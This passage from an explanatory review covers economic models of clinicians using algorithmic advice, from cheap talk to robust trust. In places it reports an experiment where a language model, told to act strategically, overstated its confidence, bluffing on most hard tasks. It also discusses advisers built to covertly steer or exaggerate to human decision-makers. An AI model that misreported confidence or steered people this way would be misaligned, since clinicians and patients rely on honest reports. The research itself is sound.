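With a precision of 0.3, the algorithm's advice would reduce the loss by 0.009 for a clinician who allowed for the overlap. Neglecting the overlap adds 0.020 to the loss, so the clinician ends up worse off than without the advice. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a wider family of losses, the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it.

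If the clinician does not allow for the overlap, the best arrangement in this example depends on the algorithm's precision. Below 0.68, the clinician alone does best. Between 0.68 and 1.10, the clinician with the advice does better than either one alone. Above 1.10, the algorithm alone does best. More overlap narrows the middle range, which disappears here at an overlap of 0.75. Beyond that, the best choice switches directly from the clinician alone to the algorithm alone when the algorithm becomes more precise than the clinician.

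Amin and colleagues conclude that a good enough algorithm will eventually do better alone than with a clinician who neglects the overlap. This conclusion holds only if the clinician never learns to discount repeated evidence. In the last column of the table, the clinician with the advice still does better than the algorithm alone at a precision of 1.3. The exact thresholds also depend on measuring loss by squared error. When the decision is whether to treat, an exaggerated probability does harm only if the exaggeration moves it across the treatment threshold.

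### Wrong beliefs about the training data

A clinician may combine the evidence correctly but have a false belief about where the advice comes from. The theorem guarantees an average gain only as calculated from the clinician's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, advice that the clinician expects to help may do harm. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for algorithms that forecast a patient's future without accounting for which treatment the patient will get. These forecasts reflect how doctors treated similar patients in the past.

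In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data had minimal treatment, much heavier treatment may extend this patient's life. If those patients had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is the better choice. The same prediction therefore supports opposite decisions, depending on how the clinician believes those patients were treated.

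A simplified version of the simulation shows how a false belief causes harm. Suppose patients of a certain weight survive four months without chemotherapy, plus one month for each unit of the dose. Past patients received 12 units on average, so the algorithm correctly forecasts 16 months. The clinician must choose between 10 and 20 units. The higher dose would actually add ten months, and the clinician will give it if the gain is more than five.

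Now suppose the clinician is right about the drug but feels sure that past patients received 25 units. If 25 units added only 12 months, each unit adds about 0.48 months, and the higher dose would add only 4.8 months. The clinician gives the lower dose, and the patient loses ten months. Without the forecast, the clinician would have made the right choice.

The clinician in this example has to be badly wrong about past doses, believing that they were at least twice their true level. Nyberg and colleagues also find that when clinicians are wrong only about the drug, the forecast corrects them and improves their decisions. Their simulations use artificial data and simple linear relationships, so they don't show how often real clinicians hold beliefs that are wrong enough to matter. They do show that neither calibration nor better reasoning fully solves the problem. A calibrated forecast correctly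 describes outcomes under past treatment, and the clinician in the example reasons correctly from a false belief about past doses.

### Recommendations as defaults

The theorem also assumes that receiving advice leaves payoffs unchanged. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, drop this assumption. In their model, a recommendation informs the decision-maker but also sets a default, and mistakes made by departing from the default carry an extra penalty. A doctor might fear missing a diagnosis after overruling an algorithm that advised a test, or want to avoid an audit. The penalty may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses relative to a reference point more strongly than equal gains, and the recommendation may set that point.

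When the earlier algorithm with a false-positive rate of 0.25 recommends treatment, the posterior p is 0.44, which is too low to act on when the threshold is 1/2. If overriding a recommendation to treat reduces the clinician's payoff by 0.2, whatever happens to the patient, then not treating is worth −0.2, while treating is still worth 2p − 1. The clinician now treats when 2p − 1 > −0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

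The clinician now follows the advice, because the average loss of 0.11 per flagged patient is smaller than the 0.2 loss from an override. Averaged over all patients, the loss is the 0.04 calculated earlier, compared with 0 if the hospital had never installed the algorithm. This is over-reliance, because the clinician knows that a flagged patient probably doesn't need the treatment.

McLaughlin and Spiess apply the extra penalty only to overrides that turn out to be wrong. Not treating is then worth −0.2p, and the threshold is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The clinician would still ignore a recommendation with a posterior of 0.44, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.25 for this algorithm to change the decision. A penalty for every override, such as a form to fill in or an automatic review, therefore distorts decisions more than an equally large penalty for wrong overrides alone.

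The researchers prove that a higher extra penalty for wrongly overriding recommendations makes people follow them more and never improves decisions. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. But informative advice can still help when the default effect is strong. In one example, the clinician and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient needs treatment exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a clinician alone is wrong 25% of the time. A recommendation to treat whenever the algorithm's number is above 1/2 cuts this to 12.5%. If the clinician also faces an extra penalty, twice that of an ordinary error, for each wrong override of a recommendation to treat, the error rate rises to 14.1%. However large the extra penalty, the rate stays below 18.75%, so the clinician still does better with the recommendation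 than without it.

Decisions get worse because clinicians are less willing to act on information that they have and the algorithm lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright as evidence that recommendations can have similar effects outside medicine. The study found that algorithmic recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

### When deferring looks like incompetence

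A clinician may also lose reputation by following advice, if colleagues take it as a sign of poor judgement. Suppose the clinician loses 0.4 in reputation by following a recommendation to treat. They will then treat only if 2p − 1 > 0.4, which raises the threshold to 0.7. The better algorithm from earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.10, gives a posterior of 0.67, so the clinician ignores it, even though following it would gain 0.08 per patient. Patients lose more from this under-reliance when the algorithm is more accurate.

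*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why more informative advice might lead to worse decisions. It distinguishes two reasons for disagreeing with an algorithm. In an attention difference, the algorithm has detected something the person overlooked, such as an abnormality on an X-ray. In a comprehension difference, both have detected the same features but interpret them differently. People find it easier to admit an oversight than to admit worse judgement. The paper cites Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), who found that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main task is to spot a nodule, than for breast imaging, which depends more on interpretation.

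In the model, some experts have perfect comprehension and others have worse comprehension than the algorithm. The experts care only about convincing an evaluator that they belong to the more skilled group. When a comprehension difference arises, the skilled experts rightly keep to their own view. The less skilled experts would make better decisions by following the algorithm, but they also keep to their own view because switching would reveal their lack of skill. The evaluator therefore learns nothing about anyone's skill.

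Experts' concern for their reputation can make it better to hide an algorithm's reasons. In the model, even skilled experts follow a recommendation given without reasons, because they can't rule out having overlooked something. Less skilled experts can then follow it too without revealing that they are less skilled. Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons makes decisions more accurate on average if enough experts are less skilled. If experts aren't concerned about their reputation, hiding the reasons usually makes decisions less accurate, because experts lose useful information. The case for hiding the reasons is also weaker when the evaluator later learns which decisions were right, because experts who reject good advice then risk being seen to be wrong.

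Some evidence supports the assumption that following advice can damage a doctor's reputation. Li and colleagues cite Arkes and colleagues (2007) and Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that people often judge physicians who use computerised decision aids to be less capable. These findings don't show how often doctors reject good advice to protect their reputation.

*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision-maker who has reasons both to follow the algorithm and to depart from it. The decision-maker wants to be right but, for any given decision, prefers the AI to be wrong. The decision-maker shares the blame with the AI if both are wrong, and gets the credit if only the decision-maker is right. The decision-maker's payoff is 1 when both are right and −1 when both are wrong.

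Suppose shared blame is the stronger motive, so that the penalty is 3 for being wrong alone and 1 for being wrong together with the AI, while being right alone is worth no more than being right together. The clinician's own judgement is right 80% of the time, and 60% of patients don't need treatment. If the AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, the clinician does best to treat only when both their own judgement and the AI indicate treatment, and is right in 81% of cases. If the AI's accuracy rises just above 75%, the clinician prefers to copy it every time, ignoring their own more accurate judgement, and is right in only 75% of cases.

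The desire for credit has the opposite effect. Suppose being right alone is worth 3, being wrong alone is no worse than being wrong together, and the AI is right 80% of the time. A clinician who is right slightly less than 75% of the time uses both her own judgment and the AI's advice and reaches 81% accuracy, while one who is slightly more accurate ignores the AI and stays at about 75%. The sudden drop in both cases depends on one clinician having exactly these payoffs. In a hospital, clinicians with different skills and motives would change strategy at different points, so the decline would be more gradual.

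### Liability for following or overriding advice

Legal liability could push clinicians in either direction. Suppose both kinds of treatment error are equally harmful to patients. The clinician also bears an extra cost F if following a recommendation to treat harms a patient, and an extra cost O if overriding it does. The threshold for treating after that recommendation becomes

(1 + F)/(2 + F + O).

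If F and O are equal, the threshold stays at 1/2, however large they are. If a court is harsher on a doctor who overrode a correct recommendation, O is larger and the threshold falls, which encourages over-reliance. If the court is harsher on a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, F is larger and the threshold rises. Knowing that doctors can be sued over AI is therefore not enough to predict whether they will rely on it too much or too little.

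The models of defaults and shared blame assume such costs for clinicians without estimating them. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite an estimate and a legal case from outside medicine. Almog and colleagues (2024) estimated that tennis umpires bear a significant psychological cost when AI overrules them. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The ruling places responsibility on the organisation that deployed the system, but it doesn't settle how a hospital and a clinician would divide the blame for a treatment decision that the clinician made after seeing a recommendation.

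Disclosure rules may also affect these costs. Li and colleagues note that a Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A patient who knows that an algorithm was involved can ask what it recommended, which could raise the cost of a harmful override, of following harmful advice, or both.

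## Trust and distrust in equilibrium when the algorithm has its own aims

As the earlier example showed, a vendor who gains from every treatment can't give useful advice in equilibrium. An adviser whose aims are closer to the clinician's can give advice that is useful, but only to a limited extent.

### Why biased advice becomes coarse

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't and sends a costless message about it. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both.

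Suppose an algorithm can determine the best dose of a drug for a patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinician knows only that every dose on the scale is equally likely to be the best. The clinician wants to give the best dose, but the algorithm's advice serves a vendor who wants the dose to be 0.1 higher. This gap is the adviser's bias. The clinician's loss is the square of the distance between the dose given and the dose the clinician wants, and the vendor's loss is defined the same way.

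The algorithm can't give exact advice in equilibrium here. If the clinician believed every number, the algorithm would add 0.1 to each one. A clinician who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the algorithm would add 0.2, and so on.

Vague advice can survive. Suppose the algorithm reports only "low" when the best dose is below some cut a, and "high" when it is above. The clinician's best response is the middle of the interval, which is a/2 after "low" and (1 + a)/2 after "high". At the cut itself the algorithm must be indifferent between the two messages, so the dose it wants, a + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two responses:

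a + 0.1 = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 0.3.

The clinician gives 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the best dose is 0.2, the algorithm aims for 0.3. Reporting "high" would lead to a dose of 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the algorithm does better by truthfully reporting "low". Coarse messages keep the algorithm truthful because it can't exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would raise the dose too far above its target.

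With bias b, the cut is at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches 0 when b is 1/4, so an adviser with a bias of 1/4 or more would report "high" for every patient, and no informative equilibrium exists. A smaller bias allows finer advice. An equilibrium with N messages exists when 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cuts | Clinician's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
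| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last row is also what the clinician would achieve with no advice, by giving everyone a dose of 0.5.

As with the vendor's recommendation earlier, there is an equilibrium in which the clinician ignores the algorithm's advice, and it exists at every level of bias, including zero. In this "babbling equilibrium", as economists call it, the algorithm sends its messages at random and the clinician gives 0.5 whatever the message. At a bias of 0.1, both would do better with two meaningful messages, but neither can bring this about by changing only its own behaviour. Distrust therefore does not prove that an adviser's aims are far from the decision-maker's.

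A difference in aims does less harm when the clinician only chooses between treating and not treating, because two messages are enough. Suppose the algorithm correctly calculates each patient's probability of needing treatment, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The clinician's threshold for treatment is 0.5, but the algorithm's is 0.4. The patients for whom it recommends treatment have an average probability of 0.6, so the clinician should follow the advice. Doing so yields 0.10 per patient, only slightly less than the 0.11 from an unbiased algorithm.

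If the algorithm instead favoured treatment above 0.1, the average among the patients it flagged would be 0.45, and the clinician would do better to treat nobody. An adviser that could commit in advance to a stricter rule would avoid this problem.

### Algorithms built to steer the decision-maker

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) uses cheap talk to model algorithms that advise judges, loan managers and other officials. In the model, the algorithm serves the institution's goal and the human is biased, for instance wanting to be more lenient to one group than the institution allows. The logic is the same as when the algorithm is the biased one, because only the gap between the two aims matters.

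Xu and Dean begin with a person who responds to recommendations by a fixed rule. In one example, a loan manager underweights high probabilities, so when the algorithm accurately reports an 80% chance of repayment, the manager decides as if the chance were 67%. An algorithm that has learned how the manager responds can report 94% instead, and the manager will then decide as if the chance were 80%. Xu and Dean say that the algorithm has full control if, for each decision it might aim for, there is a recommendation that leads the person to make it.

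The algorithm can often learn the human's habit from past decisions, even if all its recommendations were truthful. In the main example model, it can do so if the cases are varied enough and two of them looked identical to the human but received different recommendations.

Control breaks down once the human realises what the algorithm is doing. Xu and Dean let the two sides respond to each other in turn. At first, the algorithm gives truthful recommendations, and a judge who prefers higher decisions than the algorithm does adjusts them upwards. The algorithm then understates, the judge works out the true value and adjusts upwards again, and the algorithm understates further. In the limit, the algorithm recommends 0 for nearly every case, so its recommendations contain almost no information.

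When the algorithm and the person it advises respond to each other at once, the equilibria take Crawford and Sobel's form, in which the algorithm reveals only which interval contains the true value. The best of these equilibria is more informative when the algorithm's aims are closer to the person's.

Xu and Dean worry that a designer could present an algorithm as a decision aid but build it to control decisions. The human would remain accountable for outcomes the designer chose, which they call "accountability laundering". Their results limit this danger only for people who know that the algorithm is steering them, and the paper doesn't explain how anyone would find out. The paper also assumes that the algorithm knows the true value exactly and that the human has no private information. A clinician with private information could compare the advice with it and might notice the steering sooner.

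### The Confidence Game

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows how biased the adviser is, but a clinician using a new system usually doesn't know whether it is biased or how good it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) treats honesty and ability as two separate unknowns.

The players are an AI agent and a decision-maker with a series of tasks. For each task, the agent privately learns its own chance of success, which is high for an easy task and low for a hard one. It then reports "high" or "low" confidence. The decision-maker either pays the agent a fee c to do the task or does it without the agent, which always succeeds but takes effort e, where e is greater than c. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. A completed task is worth r.

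An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Arghal and colleagues point out that tuning a model on human feedback can produce such manipulative behaviour. An agent's ability is the share of tasks that are easy for it. Honesty and ability are independent of each other and never change. The decision-maker starts with a probability for each, and learns only after delegating whether the agent succeeded.

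Delegating is worth r times the chance of success, minus c. Doing the task alone is worth r − e. The decision-maker should therefore delegate when the chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. If r is 1, e is 0.5 and c is 0.1, this cutoff is 0.6. It has the same role as the treatment threshold.

### How much honesty trust requires

Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 40% of tasks are easy for an agent of average ability. If the cutoff for delegating is a 0.6 probability of success, a decision-maker who knew which tasks were easy would delegate exactly those.

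In the final round, a strategic agent has no future to protect. If high reports lead to delegation and low ones don't, it reports high every time. The high reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents. Per 100 tasks:

| Share of honest agents | Easy tasks reported high | Hard tasks reported high | Chance of success after a high report | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
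| 0.2 | 40 | 48 | 0.57 | Don't delegate |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 0.64 | Delegate |

Arghal and colleagues summarise this in a trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task when every strategic agent reports high. With average ability θ and honest share h, the index is

θ / [(1 − h)(1 − θ)].

For the decision-maker to trust the agent, the index must reach the odds at which delegating breaks even. These are (cutoff − low chance)/(high chance − cutoff), or 0.3/0.3 = 1 in the example. At an honest share of 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.48 = 0.83, so the decision-maker distrusts the agent. At 0.5, it is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, so the decision-maker trusts it. The switch from distrust to trust happens at an honest share of one third.

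Ability and honesty can substitute for each other. If 50% of tasks were easy, the index would reach 1 even with no honest agents. The simple formula applies before the decision-maker has any experience with the agent. Afterwards, beliefs about honesty and ability depend on each other, because a failure after a high report could mean either a lie or bad luck.

The decision-maker never delegates in any equilibrium below the boundary, which is the region of distrust. Above it, in the region of conditional trust, there is an equilibrium in which the decision-maker delegates after a high report but not after a low one.

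At some beliefs within the region of conditional trust, the decision-maker may delegate regardless of the report, which Arghal and colleagues call blind trust. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy, and half the agents report honestly while the other half report the opposite of the truth. Easy tasks then make up 70% of both the high and the low reports, so the report carries no information. Delegating every task is still best because the agent succeeds 72% of the time.

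Blind trust becomes impossible if the agent's reputation for honesty is too good. If 80% of agents are honest in the same example, so many low reports are true warnings that the decision-maker does better to act on them.

All of this requires the decision-maker to put a probability on the agent's honesty. Someone who can't do that may prefer a rule that guards against the worst case.

### Why strategic agents don't report honestly

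Arghal and colleagues prove that in a two-round version of the game, a strategic agent never reports truthfully in either round in equilibrium, even though having a reputation to protect might seem to give it a reason to tell the truth.

In the last round, a strategic agent with a hard task gains the fee by reporting high and loses nothing. The agent would also bluff in the first round if the decision-maker believed that every agent reported truthfully. Even easy tasks fail 10% of the time, so the decision-maker would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, and the bluff would not harm the agent's reputation. A truthful low report would forgo the fee and make the agent look less able. The belief that every agent is truthful would therefore be wrong.

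The proof for the first round excludes final-round equilibria that leave both players worse off than necessary. Without this restriction, the agent can still report truthfully in equilibrium, but only where it earns the same whatever it reports.

Reputation still has some effect when the agent would lose the decision-maker's trust by failing and keep it by succeeding. On a hard task, a bluff earns the current fee but carries a 70% risk of losing the next one. The agent bluffs every time if it values the current fee at more than 0.7 of the next. If it values the current fee at less than that, it bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. It can't stop bluffing entirely, because the decision-maker would then put failures down to bad luck again, and a bluff would no longer put the next fee at risk.

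If an agent's reputation for honesty is so strong that one failure can't destroy the decision-maker's trust, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.

The agent may also hide an easy task by reporting low, but only if the decision-maker treats a low report as a better sign than a high one. This requires honest agents to be a minority, because they make high reports a sign of an easy task.

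### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025), plays the first round. The prompt gave the model the rules, the payoffs and its true chance of success, which was either 0.85 or 0.15. It also assigned the model the role of a strategic agent of high ability and told it to maximise its total payoff. The decision-maker's cutoff was 0.60.

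The researchers created 100 situations by varying the decision-maker's beliefs about honesty and ability, and how much the first round counted relative to the second. They posed each situation 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one. The model had to state an expected payoff for each option in each round before choosing a report.

The model was given its true chances of success, yet it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones. Poor calibration therefore can't explain the 56%.

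The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 situations where trust was possible and the first round had its largest weight, the only equilibrium is to bluff every time, but the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its stated payoffs suggest two reasons. Where the decision-maker was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the probability at only 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

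Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a decision-maker who believes every report would lose from this behaviour. Averaged over the situations, they lose 68% of what they would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so scepticism can recover only the remaining 29%, even if the decision-maker knows exactly how the agent misreports.

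If every agent is strategic, a decision-maker who takes reports at face value is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. Even if all agents have high ability, the decision-maker loses 36% of the potential gain.

The 68% was calculated from the model's first-round reports. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always report high in the second round, and that the share of honest agents matches the decision-maker's beliefs. The decision-maker was a formula that applies Bayes' rule, and no people took part.

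In a further test, the researchers dropped the stated chances and gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once normally and once as the strategic agent in the game, producing 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Answers correct when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

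The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the change comes from the drop in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain, so not all of it is strategic exaggeration.

These experiments show that a language model can work out when misreporting is to its advantage and will misreport when its instructions reward it. They can't show how often deployed systems have such aims, because the prompt supplied the aim. The results come from one model and depend on the prompt's wording. Under other versions, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks rose as high as 86%, and the calculated loss reached 85%. A hospital could test a system it plans to buy in the same way, by comparing the confidence the system reports with and without a stated incentive.

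### When nobody checks the advice they ignored

In the Confidence Game, a decision-maker who doesn't delegate never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded, so a good agent that starts out in the region of distrust has no successes to show. Arghal and colleagues mention a related model by Ely and Välimäki (2003), in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him. The mechanic's concern for his reputation can lead customers to stop hiring him.

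Medical advice has a similar problem even when the adviser is honest. If a clinician decides against a biopsy, nobody may learn whether the patient needed one. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. A clinician and a machine each assess whether a patient needs a biopsy, and the clinician doesn't know which is more accurate. The clinician makes the best decision for each patient, but updates their belief about the machine only after performing a biopsy.

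Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients need a biopsy, and that a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability that the patient needs one is above 25%. A good machine flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't, while a bad machine flags 70% and 20%, respectively. The clinician alone would flag 80% and 15%, so they should defer to a good machine and overrule a bad one.

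Suppose the machine is good and the clinician follows it. Among 1,000 patients, the clinician sees 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm halves them. Together, the false alarms outweigh the correct flags, so the clinician loses faith in a machine that is better than they are. Counting the 720 patients whom the machine rightly left alone would have reversed that conclusion, but nobody did a biopsy on them.

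Once the clinician's belief has fallen far enough, they go back to their own judgement and biopsy some patients whom the machine would have spared. Their biopsies now test the machine's negative answers as well as its positive ones. The good machine does well on these tests, so the clinician starts to follow it again and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the clinician's belief never settles if the base rate is low enough, which here means below about 23%.

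A clinician can make the opposite mistake when the condition is common. Suppose the machine is bad, the base rate is 50% and the threshold for a biopsy is 1/2. A clinician who follows the machine sees 350 correct flags and 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients, which on balance count in its favour. They never discover the 150 patients it missed. If the base rate is above about 44%, the clinician may become permanently convinced that the bad machine is better than they are.

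The clinician in this model is not fully rational, because they learn nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. A clinician who knew the base rate could correct the belief by counting flags, as with the good and bad systems on the market. In the first example, a good machine would flag 260 of 1,000 patients and a bad one 300. Few clinicians keep such counts, but a hospital's software could. The hospital could also follow up a sample of the patients for whom the machine advised against a biopsy.

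Frequent overruling is weak evidence that clinicians dislike algorithms. ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), makes this point to challenge the usual explanation that people overrule algorithms because of "algorithm aversion", an inherent mistrust of machines.

Some evidence suggests that fuller feedback helps. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues (2026) in which 180 participants could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to verify it. Giving them feedback on every item, together with a score that rewarded good decisions, roughly halved how often they accepted wrong recommendations without checking. Because participants received the feedback and the score together, the study doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

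### Advisers who expect a second opinion

A clinician who doubts the hospital's algorithm may ask a personal AI assistant about the same case. Liu and Sinchaisri analyse how an adviser should respond if it can predict what the assistant will recommend but not whether the decision-maker will consult it. In their model, the decision-maker averages their own initial estimate with any advice they receive, weighted by trust as described earlier.

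Suppose the best dose is 50 milligrams and the clinician's own estimate is also 50, but the assistant would recommend 30. The clinician consults the assistant half the time. They give the hospital's algorithm the same weight as their own estimate, and the assistant twice that weight when they consult it. If the algorithm recommends 50, the clinician prescribes 50 without consulting the assistant and 40 after consulting it.

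The algorithm can reduce the average squared error by exaggerating in the opposite direction. The best recommendation is 58, which leads to a dose of 54 without the assistant and 42 with it, and lowers the average squared error from 50 to 40. But patients whose clinician doesn't consult the assistant now get the wrong dose, whereas they would have received the right one if the algorithm had recommended it.

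If the clinician always consulted the assistant, the algorithm could recommend 90 and the final dose would be exactly 50. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about whether the clinician will consult it. The error is zero when the clinician never or always does, and in this example it is largest when the clinician does so two-thirds of the time. More trust in the assistant always increases the error, but it doesn't always make the algorithm exaggerate more, because when the assistant largely determines the final dose, exaggerating has little effect on clinicians who consult it and misleads those who don't.

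The adviser in this example aims for the right dose but recommends a wrong one. An adviser with other aims could use the same formula to steer the clinician towards any target. Both approaches work only if the clinician averages the recommendations without asking why the adviser made them. Once clinicians knew that the algorithm exaggerates, they would discount its recommendations, and the advice would start to break down as in cheap talk.

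Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 participants, as part of a university course, made forecasts for an imaginary city, such as how many people would apply for a grant. Participants gave an initial forecast, saw recommendations labelled as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then gave a final forecast. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they put a weight of about 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own initial forecast.

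In some rounds, the city's AI erred by as much as the personal AI, but in the opposite direction, so a participant who averaged the two and ignored their own forecast would have been exactly right. The researchers could arrange this only because they already knew the right answers. The average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 when the city's AI gave unadjusted advice. The difference of 5.5 has a 95% interval from −4.5 to 15.4, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the exaggeration helped.

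Consultation was hard to predict in other rounds, where participants had to type in a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw the recommendation in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character one. Of the 69 participants, 20 saw it in none of the ten rounds that required a code, and three saw it in all ten. An adviser who knew only the average rate of consultation would therefore exaggerate too much for some people and too little for others.

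## How far to follow an adviser that may be misaligned

In the models of cheap talk and reputation, the clinician knows what a misaligned adviser wants, such as a higher dose or another fee. But a new algorithm's aims may differ from the clinician's in ways nobody knows. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how to use advice in that case. In its model, the adviser has a known probability a of being aligned, in which case it truthfully reports how likely it thinks the patient is to need treatment. Otherwise it is misaligned and may send any message.

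The clinician chooses a rule for responding to messages without knowing which kind of adviser is sending them, and judges the rule by its worst-case expected payoff:

a × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − a) × (lowest average payoff that a misaligned adviser could cause).

The clinician can expect at least this much whatever a misaligned adviser does. Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case because the clinician can't rule out any behaviour. They don't claim that misaligned algorithms set out to do harm.

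### When the only choice is to treat or not

Suppose the base rate is 0.4, the stakes are equal, and the adviser knows for certain which patients need treatment. Without advice, the clinician treats nobody and gets 0. A clinician who follows an aligned adviser treats exactly the 40% who need it, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. The most harmful misaligned adviser recommends treatment for the other 60% and for nobody else, which costs 0.6. The worst-case payoff from following is therefore

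0.4a − 0.6(1 − a) = a − 0.6.

Following the advice is better than ignoring it only if a is above 0.6. When a is 0.9, following it is worth at least 0.3 per patient, but when a is 0.5, it could lose 0.1 per patient.

This calculation assumes that a misaligned adviser knows the patient's condition before choosing its message, as it does in Dworczak and Smolin's model. Without that knowledge, the most harm it could do would be an average of only 0.2 per patient, by recommending treatment for everyone. Following the advice would then be worth 0.4a − 0.2(1 − a), which is positive when a is above one third.

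Doing the opposite of what a suspect adviser recommends works against a system that is usually wrong and doesn't adapt, like the lemons that were right 15% of the time. It doesn't work against a misaligned adviser that can adapt. If clinicians reversed every recommendation, such an adviser could do the most harm by giving correct advice. The clinician would then treat only patients who don't need treatment and lose 0.6 per patient, whichever kind of adviser they had.

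Dworczak and Smolin give a general threshold for choices between two actions when the clinician has no private information. Let G be the average gain from treating the patients for whom a truthful adviser would recommend it, and L the average loss from treating the others, both measured per patient in the whole group. The clinician should follow every recommendation if a is above

max(L, G) / (L + G)

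and ignore every recommendation if a is below it. In the example G is 0.4 and L is 0.6, which gives 0.6 again. So the same threshold marks the point where the adviser starts to help and the point where the clinician should trust it fully.

The threshold is never below 1/2. It equals 1/2 when L and G are equal, meaning the clinician would be undecided without advice. It is much higher for a rare condition. At a base rate of 10%, a perfectly informed adviser must be at least 90% likely to be aligned.

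A less accurate adviser must also be more likely to be aligned before it is worth following. Suppose it can only sort patients into two halves, one with a 70% chance of needing treatment and one with a 10% chance. The base rate is still 0.4, but G falls to 0.2 and L to 0.4, so the threshold rises to two thirds.

### What private information changes

When the stakes are equal and the adviser is perfectly informed, following the adviser leads to the right choice with probability at least a. A clinician acting alone makes the right choice with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, where p is the clinician's own probability that the patient needs treatment. The clinician should follow the adviser if a is above this threshold.

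Private information changes p from patient to patient, so it changes the threshold too. Suppose 60% of patients who need treatment have a certain symptom, compared with 40% of those who don't. At a base rate of 0.4, p is 0.50 for patients with the symptom and 0.31 for those without it, so the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.69.

If a is 0.65, a clinician who ignores the symptom should follow the adviser for everyone, with a worst-case payoff of 0.05 per patient. A clinician who uses the symptom should follow the adviser only for the 48% of patients who have it, and treat none of the others. This raises the worst-case payoff to 0.07. If a is 0.55, the adviser is useless to the first clinician but still helps the second with patients who have the symptom.

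A clinician with many kinds of private information will see some patients for whom p is close to 1/2. An adviser with any alignment probability above 1/2 can then help with at least a few of them.

### Trust regions

When private information varies this much, the exact probability that the adviser reports also matters. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, a set of beliefs that the clinician accepts as reported. If there are only two possible states, such as sick and healthy, the region is an interval from l to h that contains the base rate. After a report m, the clinician should act as if the adviser had reported

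- l, if m is below l;
- m, if m is between l and h;
- h, if m is above h.

The clinician then combines this number with their own findings by Bayes' rule.

In Dworczak and Smolin's medical example, a clinician decides whether to order further tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The algorithm's probability of sickness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the one that the clinician's own findings would give. Both kinds of error are equally bad. For a above 1/2, the lower edge is

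l = [√((1 − a)(1 + 2a)) − (1 − a)] / 2a,

and the upper edge is 1 − l.

| Probability of alignment | Trust region | A report of 99% counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | 50% only | 50% |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 99% |

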